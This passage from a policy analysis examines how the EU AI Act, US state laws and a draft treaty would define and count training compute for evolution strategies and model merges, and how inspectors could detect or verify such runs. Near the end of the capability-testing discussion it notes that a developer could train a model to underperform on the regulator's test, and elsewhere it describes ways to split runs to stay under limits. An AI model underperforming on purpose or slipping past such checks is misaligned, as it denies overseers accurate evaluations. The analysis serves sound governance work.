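A third example is a hobbyist who merges two models at home by averaging their weights, which changes billions of weights within minutes. This is training under the result test. Under the purpose test, it is probably not training if the hobbyist picks a recipe by intuition and never tests an alternative. If the hobbyist tries five recipes and keeps the best, the merge becomes a small search.

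### Setting a minimum size

The simplest remedy is to keep the definition broad but apply it only to large runs, as the draft treaty does with its approval threshold of 10²² FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to perform that many operations. They expect hobbyists would not exceed the threshold by accident.

The table compares several activities with this threshold, assuming that all their operations count:

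| Activity | FLOP | Compared with 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging two models with 7 billion weights | 2.1 × 10¹⁰ | About 500 billion times smaller |
| Sakana AI's search over mixtures of weights | 7.5 × 10¹⁸ | About 1,300 times smaller |
| Testing 20 models with 70 billion weights on 10,000 questions each | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | About 700 times smaller |
| ES on the Countdown puzzle, 7 billion weights | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ | About 500 times smaller |
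| Largest fine-tuning run with EGGROLL, upper estimate | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 7 times smaller |
| Sweep of 50 small training runs | 1.5 × 10²² | 1.5 times larger |

The figure for testing 20 models assumes 500 tokens per question. The threshold exempts the hobbyist and the company comparing models, but it also exempts every gradient-free fine-tuning run in the table. A threshold based on size alone cannot separate the ES run from the model comparison, because they use similar amounts of computation even though only the ES run produces an improved model.

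The state laws apply only to much larger projects. California's legislators narrowed SB 53 to leave out foundation models below the compute threshold, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. They also raised the revenue threshold for stricter duties from $100 million to $500 million a year. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ operations, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

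Exemptions give further protection. In New York, companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York law also exempts academic research on AI models at accredited colleges and universities in the state. The draft treaty would let the Coalition Technical Body make exceptions for safety evaluations, medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities it considers safe.

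An overly broad definition is therefore a minor problem under the state laws and a larger one under the draft treaty, whose approval threshold is 10,000 times lower. A lower threshold is still useful, because a limit designed for pretraining would miss the improvements that a small search can make. The draft treaty partly accounts for this with a separate limit for post-training, but that limit, 10²³ FLOP, is still thousands of times more than most of the published searches used.

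### Asking whether scores feed back into the weights

Another remedy would be to count a process as training if it uses scores or errors to produce new parameters. This would cover an ES or a merge search, where the scores shape the next set of weights, but not a company's comparison of finished models, where the scores affect only which model it chooses.

This rule would separate the ES run from the model comparison regardless of size. It would also exclude a single merge made by intuition, because no score affects its weights. The draft treaty already comes close to this rule by including only hyperparameter searches that "update parameters". The rule would also cover a search over the order of layers if "parameters" has the broad meaning the draft gives it.

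Such a rule could miss RandOpt. The method scores its noisy copies only once and keeps the best, so a developer could describe the process as a comparison of existing models. To cover RandOpt, the rule would have to apply to anyone who creates variants to select among them.

Even then, two organisations could divide the work, with one publishing a collection of variants and the other testing them. The first could publish a thousand "ready-made" models as a list of a thousand random seeds, because anyone can recreate a noisy copy of a public model from its seed and the size of the noise. The rule would have to treat coordinated work as a single process, and a regulator might find the coordination hard to prove.

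The rule could also become too broad again. Developers regularly test a model, notice a weakness and collect more training data to correct it, so the test scores influence the next weights through staff decisions. If that influence made every safety test part of a training run, developers might have a reason to test less. Limiting the rule to automatic procedures would avoid that, but a developer could then try to escape the rule by having an employee approve each round of a search.

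### Listing permitted techniques

The draft treaty would bar a new training method from runs above 10²² FLOP until the Coalition Technical Body added it to a list of approved techniques. A law that listed forbidden methods would instead have to be updated as new ones appeared. Scher and colleagues do not specify which techniques would be on the approved list. If it omitted ES, a developer could not use ES in a run of 5 × 10²² FLOP, even though the draft would allow a run of that size with an approved method.

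The list would also help inspectors, who would only need to check that the code uses no unfamiliar methods, not predict how powerful those methods might become. Scher and colleagues add that a novel method in the code would itself be evidence of restricted research.

The drawback is that harmless methods would also have to wait for approval. ES can train compressed models and use less memory than backpropagation, which mainly helps people with little hardware. Most of them would stay below the threshold and would not need the list. A company with a large, harmless project would have to persuade the Coalition Technical Body, and either the United States or China could veto the decision.

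California has a milder way of updating its rules. By 1 January 2027, and each year after, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to change SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. It must consider, among other things, whether people outside the company can verify that a definition applies. "Training" is not on the list for review, but the department could address new methods through its recommendations on "frontier model".

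A list of permitted techniques cannot replace a definition of training, because inspectors check code only if the developer reports a training run. A developer who thinks of a search as a series of inference jobs would not submit the code for it. To enforce the list, inspectors would also have to find the training runs that developers do not report.

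## Which operations would count towards a compute threshold?

If a law treats an evolutionary search as training, a regulator still has to decide which of the search's operations to count. The most detailed official rules are in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act. The annex has no rule specifically for evolutionary methods, but several of its general rules are relevant to them.

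The Commission published the guidelines in July 2025 and formally adopted them that November. They do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

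The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* amended the AI Act in July 2026. Most notably, it gives organisations more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk AI systems. It does not suspend or defer the existing obligations for general-purpose models, according to *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe.

### Two definitions of training compute

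In the July text, the Commission uses training compute for three purposes. A model that can generate language, or images or video from text, is normally a general-purpose model if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP. If its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Act presumes that it poses systemic risk, and its provider must assess and reduce that risk. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for the result only if the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original's training.

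The Commission requires providers to count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities when checking it against the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk. For other models, it counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates".

An evolution strategy (ES) fits both definitions. The formula for the update uses every copy's score, so the forward passes that produce those scores contribute directly to the update.

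A merge search fits the narrower definition less well, because it finds a recipe for merging models instead of updating weights step by step. A developer far below 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore argue that the search does not count. At the 10²⁵ threshold this argument is much weaker, because the search clearly contributed to the model's capabilities.

### Do rejected variants count?

The Commission exempts "purely diagnostic processes", such as model evaluations and red-teaming (in which testers try to make a model misbehave), but only if they do not help to enhance the model's capabilities. Scoring variants in an evolutionary search is not purely diagnostic, even though it takes the form of an evaluation, because the scores determine the next weights or the next recipe.

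The rule on synthetic data, which is training data generated by a model, supports this reading. Suppose a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. Unless the data is public, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all 100 to select those 10. The same reasoning applies to a search that tests 1,000 merges and keeps one. If only the merge that was kept counted, the compute counted for Sakana AI's search over mixtures of weights would fall from 7.5 × 10¹⁸ to 7.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.

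An ES hardly needs this argument, because copies with bad scores shape the update as much as copies with good ones.

There is a reasonable case against counting rejected merges. The rule on synthetic data concerns text that a model later trains on, and a merged model never trains on the answers from the search. Its weights depend only on the parent models and the recipe. A developer who guessed the recipe on the first attempt would get the same model, and it seems odd for two identical models to have different amounts of training compute. Rejected merges also resemble failed experiments, some of which the Commission exempts.

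However, the same oddity arises with synthetic data. If a developer rejects 90 samples to get 10 good ones, the Commission counts the compute used to generate the rejects, even though a luckier developer might get 10 good samples from only 10 attempts. The Commission's exemption for failed experiments covers only compute that helps "through lessons learnt by humans", whereas in an automatic search the algorithm itself uses the failures. The better reading is therefore that rejected variants count whenever an algorithm uses their scores to choose or change the weights.

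This reading would complicate the accounting for ordinary training. Developers often save several versions of a model, test them and release the best. Those tests help to select the final weights, so they would count too. They use little compute, but developers would have to separate them from purely diagnostic tests.

The table applies the annex to the different parts of a search:

| Part of the search | Closest rule | Counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP? |
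|---|---|---|
| Forward passes of noisy copies in an ES | Compute that contributes directly to updates | Yes |
| Merges that an automatic search tests and rejects | Discarded synthetic data | Probably |
| Running another model to score the answers | Compute that contributes to capabilities | Probably |
| Training that other model | Exemption for auxiliary models | No |
| Recreating noise from a seed to save memory | Exemption for recalculating intermediate results | Unclear, but usually tiny |
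| A failed search that only taught the staff something | Exemption for lessons learnt by humans | No |
| Testing the finished model | Exemption for diagnosis | No |

### The Joint Research Centre study

The closest precedent is in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues. They wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but it does not represent the Commission's position. They propose counting a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates inputs that are specific to the model and depend on its current state.

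They apply these questions to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations, which took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP. Learning from the move took about 10¹¹ FLOP. The researchers count both, so the search makes up more than 99% of the total. They include the search because they think the positions it produced would lose much of their value for training a different network. The scores in an ES are even more specific to one network, because they measure the effects of random changes to one particular set of weights.

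Elsewhere in the study, however, Erben and colleagues would leave out discarded branches, failed experiments, and operations whose outputs never feed into "gradient computations affecting the deployed model". Read literally, the quoted wording could exclude a whole ES run, since an ES only estimates a gradient. The researchers probably did not intend this, because they wrote their criteria with ordinary training in mind and their reasoning about AlphaGo Zero does not depend on gradients.

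Their advice builds on 2024 guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. They call this guidance a useful baseline on which several leading developers agree, but say it needs additions to cover cumulative compute fully. The Forum's guidance therefore does not settle how to treat rejected variants either.

Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of a model's training compute. An ES run uses a third as many operations per token as pretraining, so it would stay below 20% until its copies of the model had processed three quarters as many tokens as were used in pretraining. Regulators could still ask for details of a smaller run if it seemed risky. The Commission's annex has no such exemption, but it accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%.

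### Formulas and number formats

For networks trained with forward and backward passes, the Commission suggests multiplying the number of forward passes by the operations in one forward and one backward pass combined. An ES runs only forward passes, so this formula would give three times the true figure, well outside the 30% margin. The formula is only an example, so a developer can and should count the forward passes alone.

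The alternative is to multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. This works for any training method, but that share is easy to get wrong. The Commission's examples assume 50%. The slow merge search on a gaming card, described earlier, would reach only about 1%, so assuming 50% would overstate its compute by a factor of about fifty.

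EGG, the small language model trained from scratch by evolution, uses only whole numbers. The AI Act sets its threshold in floating-point operations, so a developer could argue that training such a model used none. The Commission says that "all operations should be counted equally, independently of floating-point precision". "All operations" includes whole-number arithmetic, but the mention of floating-point precision suggests that the drafters were thinking of floating-point formats. Counting integer operations fits the purpose of the rule better, since a model's abilities do not depend on whether its arithmetic is labelled integer or floating-point, but the wording leaves room for dispute.

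Erben and colleagues also recommend counting operations equally at every precision. They report that models trained with 32-bit and 16-bit numbers differ only marginally if the number of operations is the same. Their treatment of BitNet, a design with one-bit weights, is harder to reconcile with that recommendation. They recommend counting the operations that such a model actually performs, but they calculate their example figure from energy use. BitNet's operations use about 38 times less energy than 16-bit ones, so they divide the usual 6 FLOP per weight per token by 38 and get 0.16.

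On that basis, a developer could train a BitNet model 38 times as long before reaching a threshold. Dividing by 38 would also reduce the figure for an ES from 2 to about 0.05. A rule that discounts low-precision arithmetic would further favour gradient-free training, because one of its main attractions is that it works on models with very coarse weights.

### Merging models with a shared ancestor

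For merged models, the Commission counts "the training compute used to train the combined model weights". It applies the same rule to models that incorporate existing weights in other ways, which should cover a model made by joining layers from several parent models. Training the parent models then accounts for nearly all of the compute counted.

The wording is ambiguous if the parents have a common ancestor, as they do in almost every successful merge. Suppose a base model took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Three developers each fine-tune it with another 10²³ FLOP, and someone merges the results:

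| Method of counting | Calculation | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Count the base once | 4 × 10²⁴ + 3 × 10²³ | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Add up the parents' totals | 3 × 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.23 × 10²⁵ |

Adding the parents' totals together puts the merged model above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, although none of the parents comes near it. Whether the law presumes that the merged model poses systemic risk therefore depends on whether those totals are added. Counting rejected variants makes no practical difference here, because if the base had 70 billion weights, a search with 1,000 trials of 1,000 problems would add only about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

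The annex does not settle how to count compute when parent models share a base. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the shared base once and adding only the compute unique to each parent. Their recommendation is outside advice, though regulators may find it persuasive.

The best argument for counting the base model's compute once is that the AI Act refers to the cumulative amount of computation used for training, and the base was trained only once. Adding up the totals for each model would also give absurd results for weight averaging, which the Commission's rule covers. Developers often average several versions saved during a single training run. If all the compute used to reach each version were counted separately, averaging the last ten would multiply the compute of an ordinary run by almost ten.

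If one company trains and merges all the models, another passage supports the lower figure. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its large pretraining run as part of that model's lifecycle, and gives merging as an example. The three fine-tuned versions would then be stages of one model, so counting their shared pretraining three times would make little sense.

That passage does not help an outsider who merges models from three different companies. If the outsider knows only each parent model's published total, adding the totals is the simplest method. It may also be the only cautious method if the companies do not disclose where their weights came from.

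If two models share no ancestor and each took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, merging them gives a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the Commission's rule. Erben and colleagues reach the same figure for a merge. But when a model uses existing weights as building blocks, such as several networks combined into one larger one, they would count only the largest component, which gives 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A model made by joining layers from two parents could fall under either the merge rule or the largest-component rule. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could exploit the more lenient rule to hide compute.

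### Modifying someone else's model

Most evolutionary searches start from a model that another organisation has released. The Commission treats the person who modifies a model as its provider, with a provider's legal duties, only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of a significant change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

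The limit is relative because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model. If the person modifying the model does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models.

If a developer pretrained a model with P weights on D tokens by backpropagation, a third of the pretraining compute is 2P × D operations. An ES run in which the copies process a total of T tokens takes 2P × T operations. Whatever the model's size, the run therefore exceeds a third of the pretraining compute only if the copies process more tokens than the developer used in pretraining (T > D).

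Current searches use far less than a third of the compute that trained the original model. The Countdown run processed about 1.5 billion tokens, while a model of that size may have been pretrained on 10 trillion, nearly 7,000 times as many. EGGROLL's largest fine-tuning run processed at most about 50 billion. The Commission expects few modifications of any kind to reach a third at present and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

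When models are merged, it is not clear which parent is the original model. In the example above, an outsider might call one fine-tuned version the original, which sets the limit at about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The search is far below this limit, even when combined with the 2 × 10²³ FLOP used to fine-tune the other two parents. But if the modification includes those parents' full training compute, it comes to 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the outsider becomes a provider. The uncertainty about shared ancestors therefore also affects this rule.

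A company that exceeds the limit takes on duties only for its own changes if the original is an ordinary general-purpose model. If the original poses systemic risk, the company must notify the Commission, which presumes that the new version poses systemic risk too.

### How the draft treaty counts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, avoids some of these problems. It counts the operations in a training run, and its definitions don't exempt evaluations that form part of the run. The operations used to evaluate each variant therefore count, even if the variant is rejected.

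The draft's limits apply to either the total number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit floating-point operations, whichever is higher. The draft does not give a conversion, but its measure of chip capacity is proportional to the number of bits. On that basis, 10²² operations on 32-bit numbers count as 2 × 10²², and 10²² operations on 8-bit numbers still count as 10²², so a developer cannot reduce the total by using fewer than 16 bits per number. The rule also covers a model like EGG more clearly than the Commission's wording does, because it refers to mathematical operations in whatever format the developer uses.

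The limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training applies only to the new run. In the merge example, if the base existed before the treaty, its 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would not count towards the total, however many parents descend from it. A developer could not train a new base with that much compute, because the draft's general limit is 10²⁴ FLOP.

This makes the limit much stricter than the European one-third rule for large models. For a base model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the one-third rule allows about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of modification before any new duties apply, while the treaty prohibits anything above 10²³ FLOP.

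Counting per run also has a weakness, because the articles that set the limits contain no rule for adding up successive runs. A developer could carry out an ES run just below 10²³ FLOP and then start another from the result. Inspectors would have to approve each of these runs, since they exceed 10²² FLOP, but would not have to approve a series of runs just below 10²². An ES is easy to stop and restart because each round needs only the current weights.

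A limit on operations also lets an ES process more tokens than GRPO. For a model with 100 billion weights, an ES can process 500 billion tokens within 10²³ FLOP, while GRPO can process only about 125 billion. The ES may need the extra tokens to reach the same accuracy.

### When operations are a poor measure

Compute thresholds are based on the observation that models trained with more compute are usually more capable. Models trained by evolutionary methods can be more or less capable than their training compute would suggest.

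Sakana AI's merge search produced a model that did far better than its parents in Japanese mathematics, but the search used too few operations to reach any threshold designed for pretraining. Adding the parents' training compute makes the total substantial, but that total can exaggerate what the merge achieved. Erben and colleagues warn that a merged model's capabilities do not grow in proportion to its parents' compute, and that counting all of that compute could discourage a useful technique.

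A search can also use a lot of compute for very little gain. By the earlier estimate, pretraining a model with 7 billion weights by ES would cross the 10²⁵ threshold, while backpropagation on the same text would stay far below it. Even if the two models were equally good, the AI Act would presume that only the first poses systemic risk. The first model's provider could present evidence that the model is far from the most advanced. But the Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider, whose duties continue until the Commission accepts the argument.

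Ordinary training has a milder form of the same problem. Erben and colleagues give the example of Tülu 405B, an open model that its developers refined by training it to prefer better answers. This step took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used in the model's earlier training, and raised its average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. They also discuss the researcher Sara Hooker's broader objection that compute is an unreliable guide to risk because smaller models increasingly outperform larger ones.

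Erben and colleagues reply that a threshold only has to pick out the models at the frontier, perhaps the top 10 to 20, for closer examination, so they would raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. For dangerous models that use less compute, they point to the Commission's power to designate a model based on its capabilities or impact. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, regardless of how the developer trained the model.

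That power is the most promising answer to a merge that uses little compute, because the regulator can test the finished model without reconstructing the search. It would also avoid treating a failed model as powerful just because it took a lot of compute to produce. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to base their limits on capabilities. They use compute because they want to stop dangerous models from being created at all, and nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it.

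Capability tests have weaknesses too. Erben and colleagues note that results depend on how testers phrase the questions, that most tests cover narrow skills, and that developers can make a model underperform on purpose. Evolutionary search makes deliberate underperformance easy, because it can optimise any score the developer can compute. A developer could reward a model for solving hard problems and penalise it for doing well on the regulator's published test.

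A search can also inflate a test score without improving the model much, as EvoGM's results on MMLU-Pro showed. Regulators would therefore need to test models on questions the developer has not seen. For a merge or a short ES run, such a test would often be more informative than a count of operations, but regulators can test only the models they know about.

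## What could an inspector see?

The draft treaty's definition of a training run includes evolution strategies (ES), but inspectors can't enforce it on an undeclared run without some sign that the run is taking place. Declared runs are easier to inspect, because inspectors only have to check that the declaration is true.

### Energy per token

Rahman and Tajdari took one sample per second of nine readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, of which 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier told training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, using 30 seconds of readings. Detection fell to 43–87% for the hardest types of disguised training, which the classifier had not seen before.

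Part of the signal is that training uses about three times as much energy per token as inference, because of its backward passes. Rahman and Tajdari argue that an operator cannot close this gap without giving up weight updates. But an evolution strategy updates the weights without a backward pass, so its energy per token should be close to that of inference.

The study lists no workload that updates weights using forward passes alone. The closest was an image classifier that ran only forward passes and never changed its weights, which the study counted as non-training. The 98.2% figure therefore does not apply to ES.

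A probe outside the chip gives similar results and does not rely on readings that the operator's software could falsify. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier identified the type of work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen.

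The clearest sign of training in Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings was a brief dip in power while the chip rewrote the weights, a step limited by memory speed. An ES also rewrites all the weights after each round, and Qiu and colleagues' version does so before and after testing each copy too. These steps might leave a similar dip, but this is a guess, because Gargiulo and Kulp recorded only training by backpropagation.

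### The rhythm of a data centre's power

In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips compute at the same time and then exchange gradients, about once a second. The data centre's power draw rises and falls with this cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that tracks this cycle even if its timing drifts.

The detector was tested on simulated five-minute recordings of power use, in which one main workload used 90% of the computing power. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector found at least 96% of training runs and raised a false alarm on 1% of inference workloads. It needed a meter that takes at least two readings a second.

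This study did not test forward-pass-only updates either. Its simulated training runs alternate forward and backward passes with an exchange of gradients, and the detector looks for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. An ES round usually takes longer. An H100 needs about 4 milliseconds to read 7 billion weights from memory, so a 500-token answer takes at least 2 seconds. If eight chips share 30 copies of the model, at least one chip must test four of them, which takes more than 8 seconds. The 96% figure does not apply to such a run, although an inspector could look for slower cycles.

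Even then, a regular cycle would not prove that a run was training a model. Kimpson and colleagues warn that bulk evaluation of a model may produce a similar rhythm, and an ES run consists mostly of bulk evaluation.

### Checking chips against a declaration

An inspector can instead check whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current on one chip running a small language model. The paper's detector learned only from the declared work, which was reading prompts, generating text and standing idle. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples taken during model training, and it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of continuous monitoring.

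Kimpson did not test ES, but this approach does not need examples of ES. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference recordings, the detector flagged all of it, so it can tell two kinds of ordinary inference apart. It might also tell an ES run from serving customers on the same model, but only an experiment could confirm that.

An alarm indicates undeclared work of any kind, since the detector flagged non-AI work as readily as training. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but doesn't prove a violation. Inspectors have to witness the reference recordings, because a faulty reference can make the detector miss training without any warning.

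An inspector can also use power readings to put an upper limit on how much computation an operator could have hidden. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, 2026) studies this limit for any type of computation, which suits a rule that counts forward passes. The limit is loose with power readings alone, but Kimpson reports that it becomes much tighter once the inspector can re-run the declared work.

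*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* combines these ideas in what it calls compute accounting. The operator lists every job, and inspectors re-run some of them in a data centre that all sides trust. They then add up the verified chip time and check whether the remaining time would be enough for a violation. According to the paper, a data centre that all sides trust would be hard to achieve.

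An inspector could detect an ES run that an operator had declared as inference on a fixed model by re-running some of the work on that model. ES learns only if its copies of the model score differently, so some of their answers must differ from the declared model's. The inspector would still have to rule out rounding as the cause of any differences.

Accounting works better for large runs than for small ones. At full speed, 16 H100 chips could finish the Countdown run with 7 billion weights in about 22 minutes. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty allows up to 16 such chips outside monitored facilities, so inspectors might never see a run of this size, though the draft would not require approval for it.

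### What a declared run looks like from inside

An inspector with access to the developer's logs and code would find several marks of a search:

| Mark | ES on Countdown | Sakana AI's search over mixtures | Where else it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same tasks, scored repeatedly | 200 problems, 15,000 times each | 1,069 problems, 1,000 times each | Benchmark tests |
| Many variants of one model | 15,000 noisy copies | 1,000 merges | Services that host customers' fine-tuned models |
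| Different weights at the end | Yes | Yes | Compressing a finished model |
| Scores that determine the new weights | Yes | Yes, through the recipe | Reinforcement learning |

The first three marks also appear in work that few people would call training. The fourth is the most informative, and an inspector can find it by reading the code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that code inspections could be ready in one to two years. These inspections need extensive access, which creates security risks, and inspectors may struggle to confirm that the code they read is the code the chips run. The draft treaty's list of approved techniques depends on the same kind of inspection.

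Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips so that they could count them and install sensors. But the hardware looks the same whether it is serving customers or running an ES. Interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers could reveal what a job is for.

Inspectors could also compare hashes of the weights before and after a job. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if any weight changes. If an operator declares that a job only runs inference on a fixed model, the hash should stay the same. This check works for any training method, but it cannot show which method changed the weights.

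A more ambitious proposal is to monitor changes to the weights in a chip's memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says this could be possible within three years, but that it is unclear how to implement it or how reliable it would be. It also discusses blocking backpropagation on the chips, which it says may be impossible. Even if blocking worked, it would not stop an ES. Chips that run only approved code for a named model would be a more general safeguard.

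### Recomputing an ES run from its seeds and scores

A declared ES run is unusually easy to check. An inspector who has its starting weights, settings, random seeds and scores can repeat every update, and so reproduce the final weights, without running the model.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes MeZO, a method that uses one noise direction per update. For a model with 66 billion weights, a record of 20,000 updates takes up less than 0.1 megabytes. Rebuilding the tuned model from that record requires no forward passes or training data.

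An ES run with 30 copies and 500 rounds produces 15,000 pairs of seeds and scores. At eight bytes per seed and four per score, they take up 180 kilobytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights. To recompute the trained weights from these pairs, the inspector also needs the starting weights, the noise scale, the learning rate, the number format and the exact random number generator.

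*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) publishes a similar set of items for each run, including a random seed and hashes of the starting weights, settings and final weights. An inspector could use hashes like these to confirm that a developer had not changed the files later.

The check has two parts:

1. **Rebuild the weights.** The inspector regenerates the noise from each seed and applies the 500 updates. At 20 operations per weight for each seed, this takes 15,000 × 20 × 7 billion = 2.1 × 10¹⁵ operations, a ten-thousandth of the original run.
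2. **Rescore some copies.** The inspector picks copies at random, rebuilds each one from its seed and the weights at the start of its round, and runs it on the training problems. Rescoring 150 copies takes about 1% of the original computation.

Only the second part can show that the scores came from the declared task, because the first part takes the scores as given. If a share f of the scores is false, the chance that a random sample of k copies includes none of the false ones is about (1 − f)ᵏ. If 5% of the scores are false, a sample of 150 copies will almost certainly include at least one of them. If only 1% are false, a sample of that size has a 22% chance of missing them all, and the inspector needs about 300 copies to reduce that chance to 5%.

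Rescoring is simplest when a program checks the answers. If another model graded them, the inspector needs that model too. If people graded them, the inspector cannot repeat their judgements exactly.

The record also helps the inspector estimate how much computation the training used. Every copy's score affects the update, so if the developer left some copies out of the record, the rebuilt weights would normally no longer match. The inspector can therefore count the copies in the record and estimate the tokens per copy from the sample. The count does not include earlier runs the developer abandoned, because they had no effect on the final weights.

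The record needs as much protection as the tuned model. If the starting model is public, anyone who obtains the 180-kilobyte record and the settings can rebuild the tuned model.

### Rounding differences

Chips round the result of each operation, and different chips or programs may add the same numbers in a different order, so the inspector's weights may differ slightly from the developer's. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) warns that in ordinary fine-tuning, the same seeds may not reproduce every weight exactly unless the software forces the chip to calculate in a repeatable way.

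Qiu and colleagues' method adds noise to the weights and later subtracts it, which introduces another source of error. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.00456 to a weight of 0.998 gives 1.00 after rounding, and subtracting 0.00456 again gives 0.995 instead of the original 0.998. To reproduce the final weights exactly, the inspector would have to repeat these steps in the same order and know which machine tested which copies.

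A simpler solution is to accept small differences. With the Countdown settings, a typical weight moves by about 0.0005 × √(500/30) ≈ 0.002 over the whole run, so the inspector could accept only differences much smaller than that. Models that use only whole numbers, such as EGG, avoid the problem because adding whole numbers involves no rounding.

Rounding can also affect the scores, because a tiny difference may change which token is most probable, and the rest of the answer may then change too. With 200 problems, one answer changing from right to wrong lowers the score by half a percentage point.

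*The Price of an Explanation* (2026) gives an example from a different kind of search, in which a language model run by an outside company helped write programs. In eight runs with identical seeds and starting samples, 23 of 120 tasks received different scores because the model's responses varied. An inspector who uses the developer's own software and type of chip should see smaller differences, but still has to decide in advance how large a difference to accept.

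Backpropagation can also leave a record that inspectors can check, but it takes more work. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a signed fingerprint of the weights and data at every update and replay a random sample of updates. They tested this on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. At the largest size, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory.

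An inspector replaying a backpropagation step needs the weights from just before it and has to repeat the forward and backward passes. With an evolution strategy, the inspector can rebuild the weights at any round from the seeds and scores alone. Signing each round's results before the next round starts would still help by preventing the developer from rewriting the record afterwards.

### The record a merge leaves

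The record needed for a merge is even shorter. It consists of the parent models, the recipe and, if the recipe drops changes at random, the random seed. The recipe for Sakana AI's Japanese mathematics model has six settings. An inspector who has the parent models can use the recipe to rebuild the merged model with a few operations per weight.

Sometimes the inspector can work out the recipe from the models alone. If the merged model is a plain weighted average of two parents, and a weight is 0.8 in the first parent, 0.2 in the second and 0.65 in the merged model, the first parent's share is (0.65 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.75. Every other weight with the same mixing setting should give the same share. In a merge that only reorders layers, each layer is an exact copy of a parent's layer, so the inspector can find the order by comparing them directly.

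However, rebuilding a merge does not show how much computation the search used. The same six settings could come from 1,000 trials or from one lucky guess. To count the trials, the inspector needs a log of the candidates. A log of 1,000 candidates, each with six settings and a score, contains 7,000 numbers, or about 28 kilobytes. If the log also includes the search algorithm's seed and starting settings, the inspector can rerun the algorithm with the recorded scores and check that it produces the recorded candidates.

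*LESS* (2026) keeps a log like this for an evolutionary search over network designs. The log records each candidate's settings and error, and the paper's checks require that the full number of candidates be present and that others be able to replay the selection. In one test, all 780 candidate records matched those of an earlier run, including the errors and the winners.

A developer who merges models could keep the same kind of log, but an inspector could not use the finished model to confirm that the log was complete. If the developer ran an earlier search and left it out of the log, the merged weights would still match the recipe.
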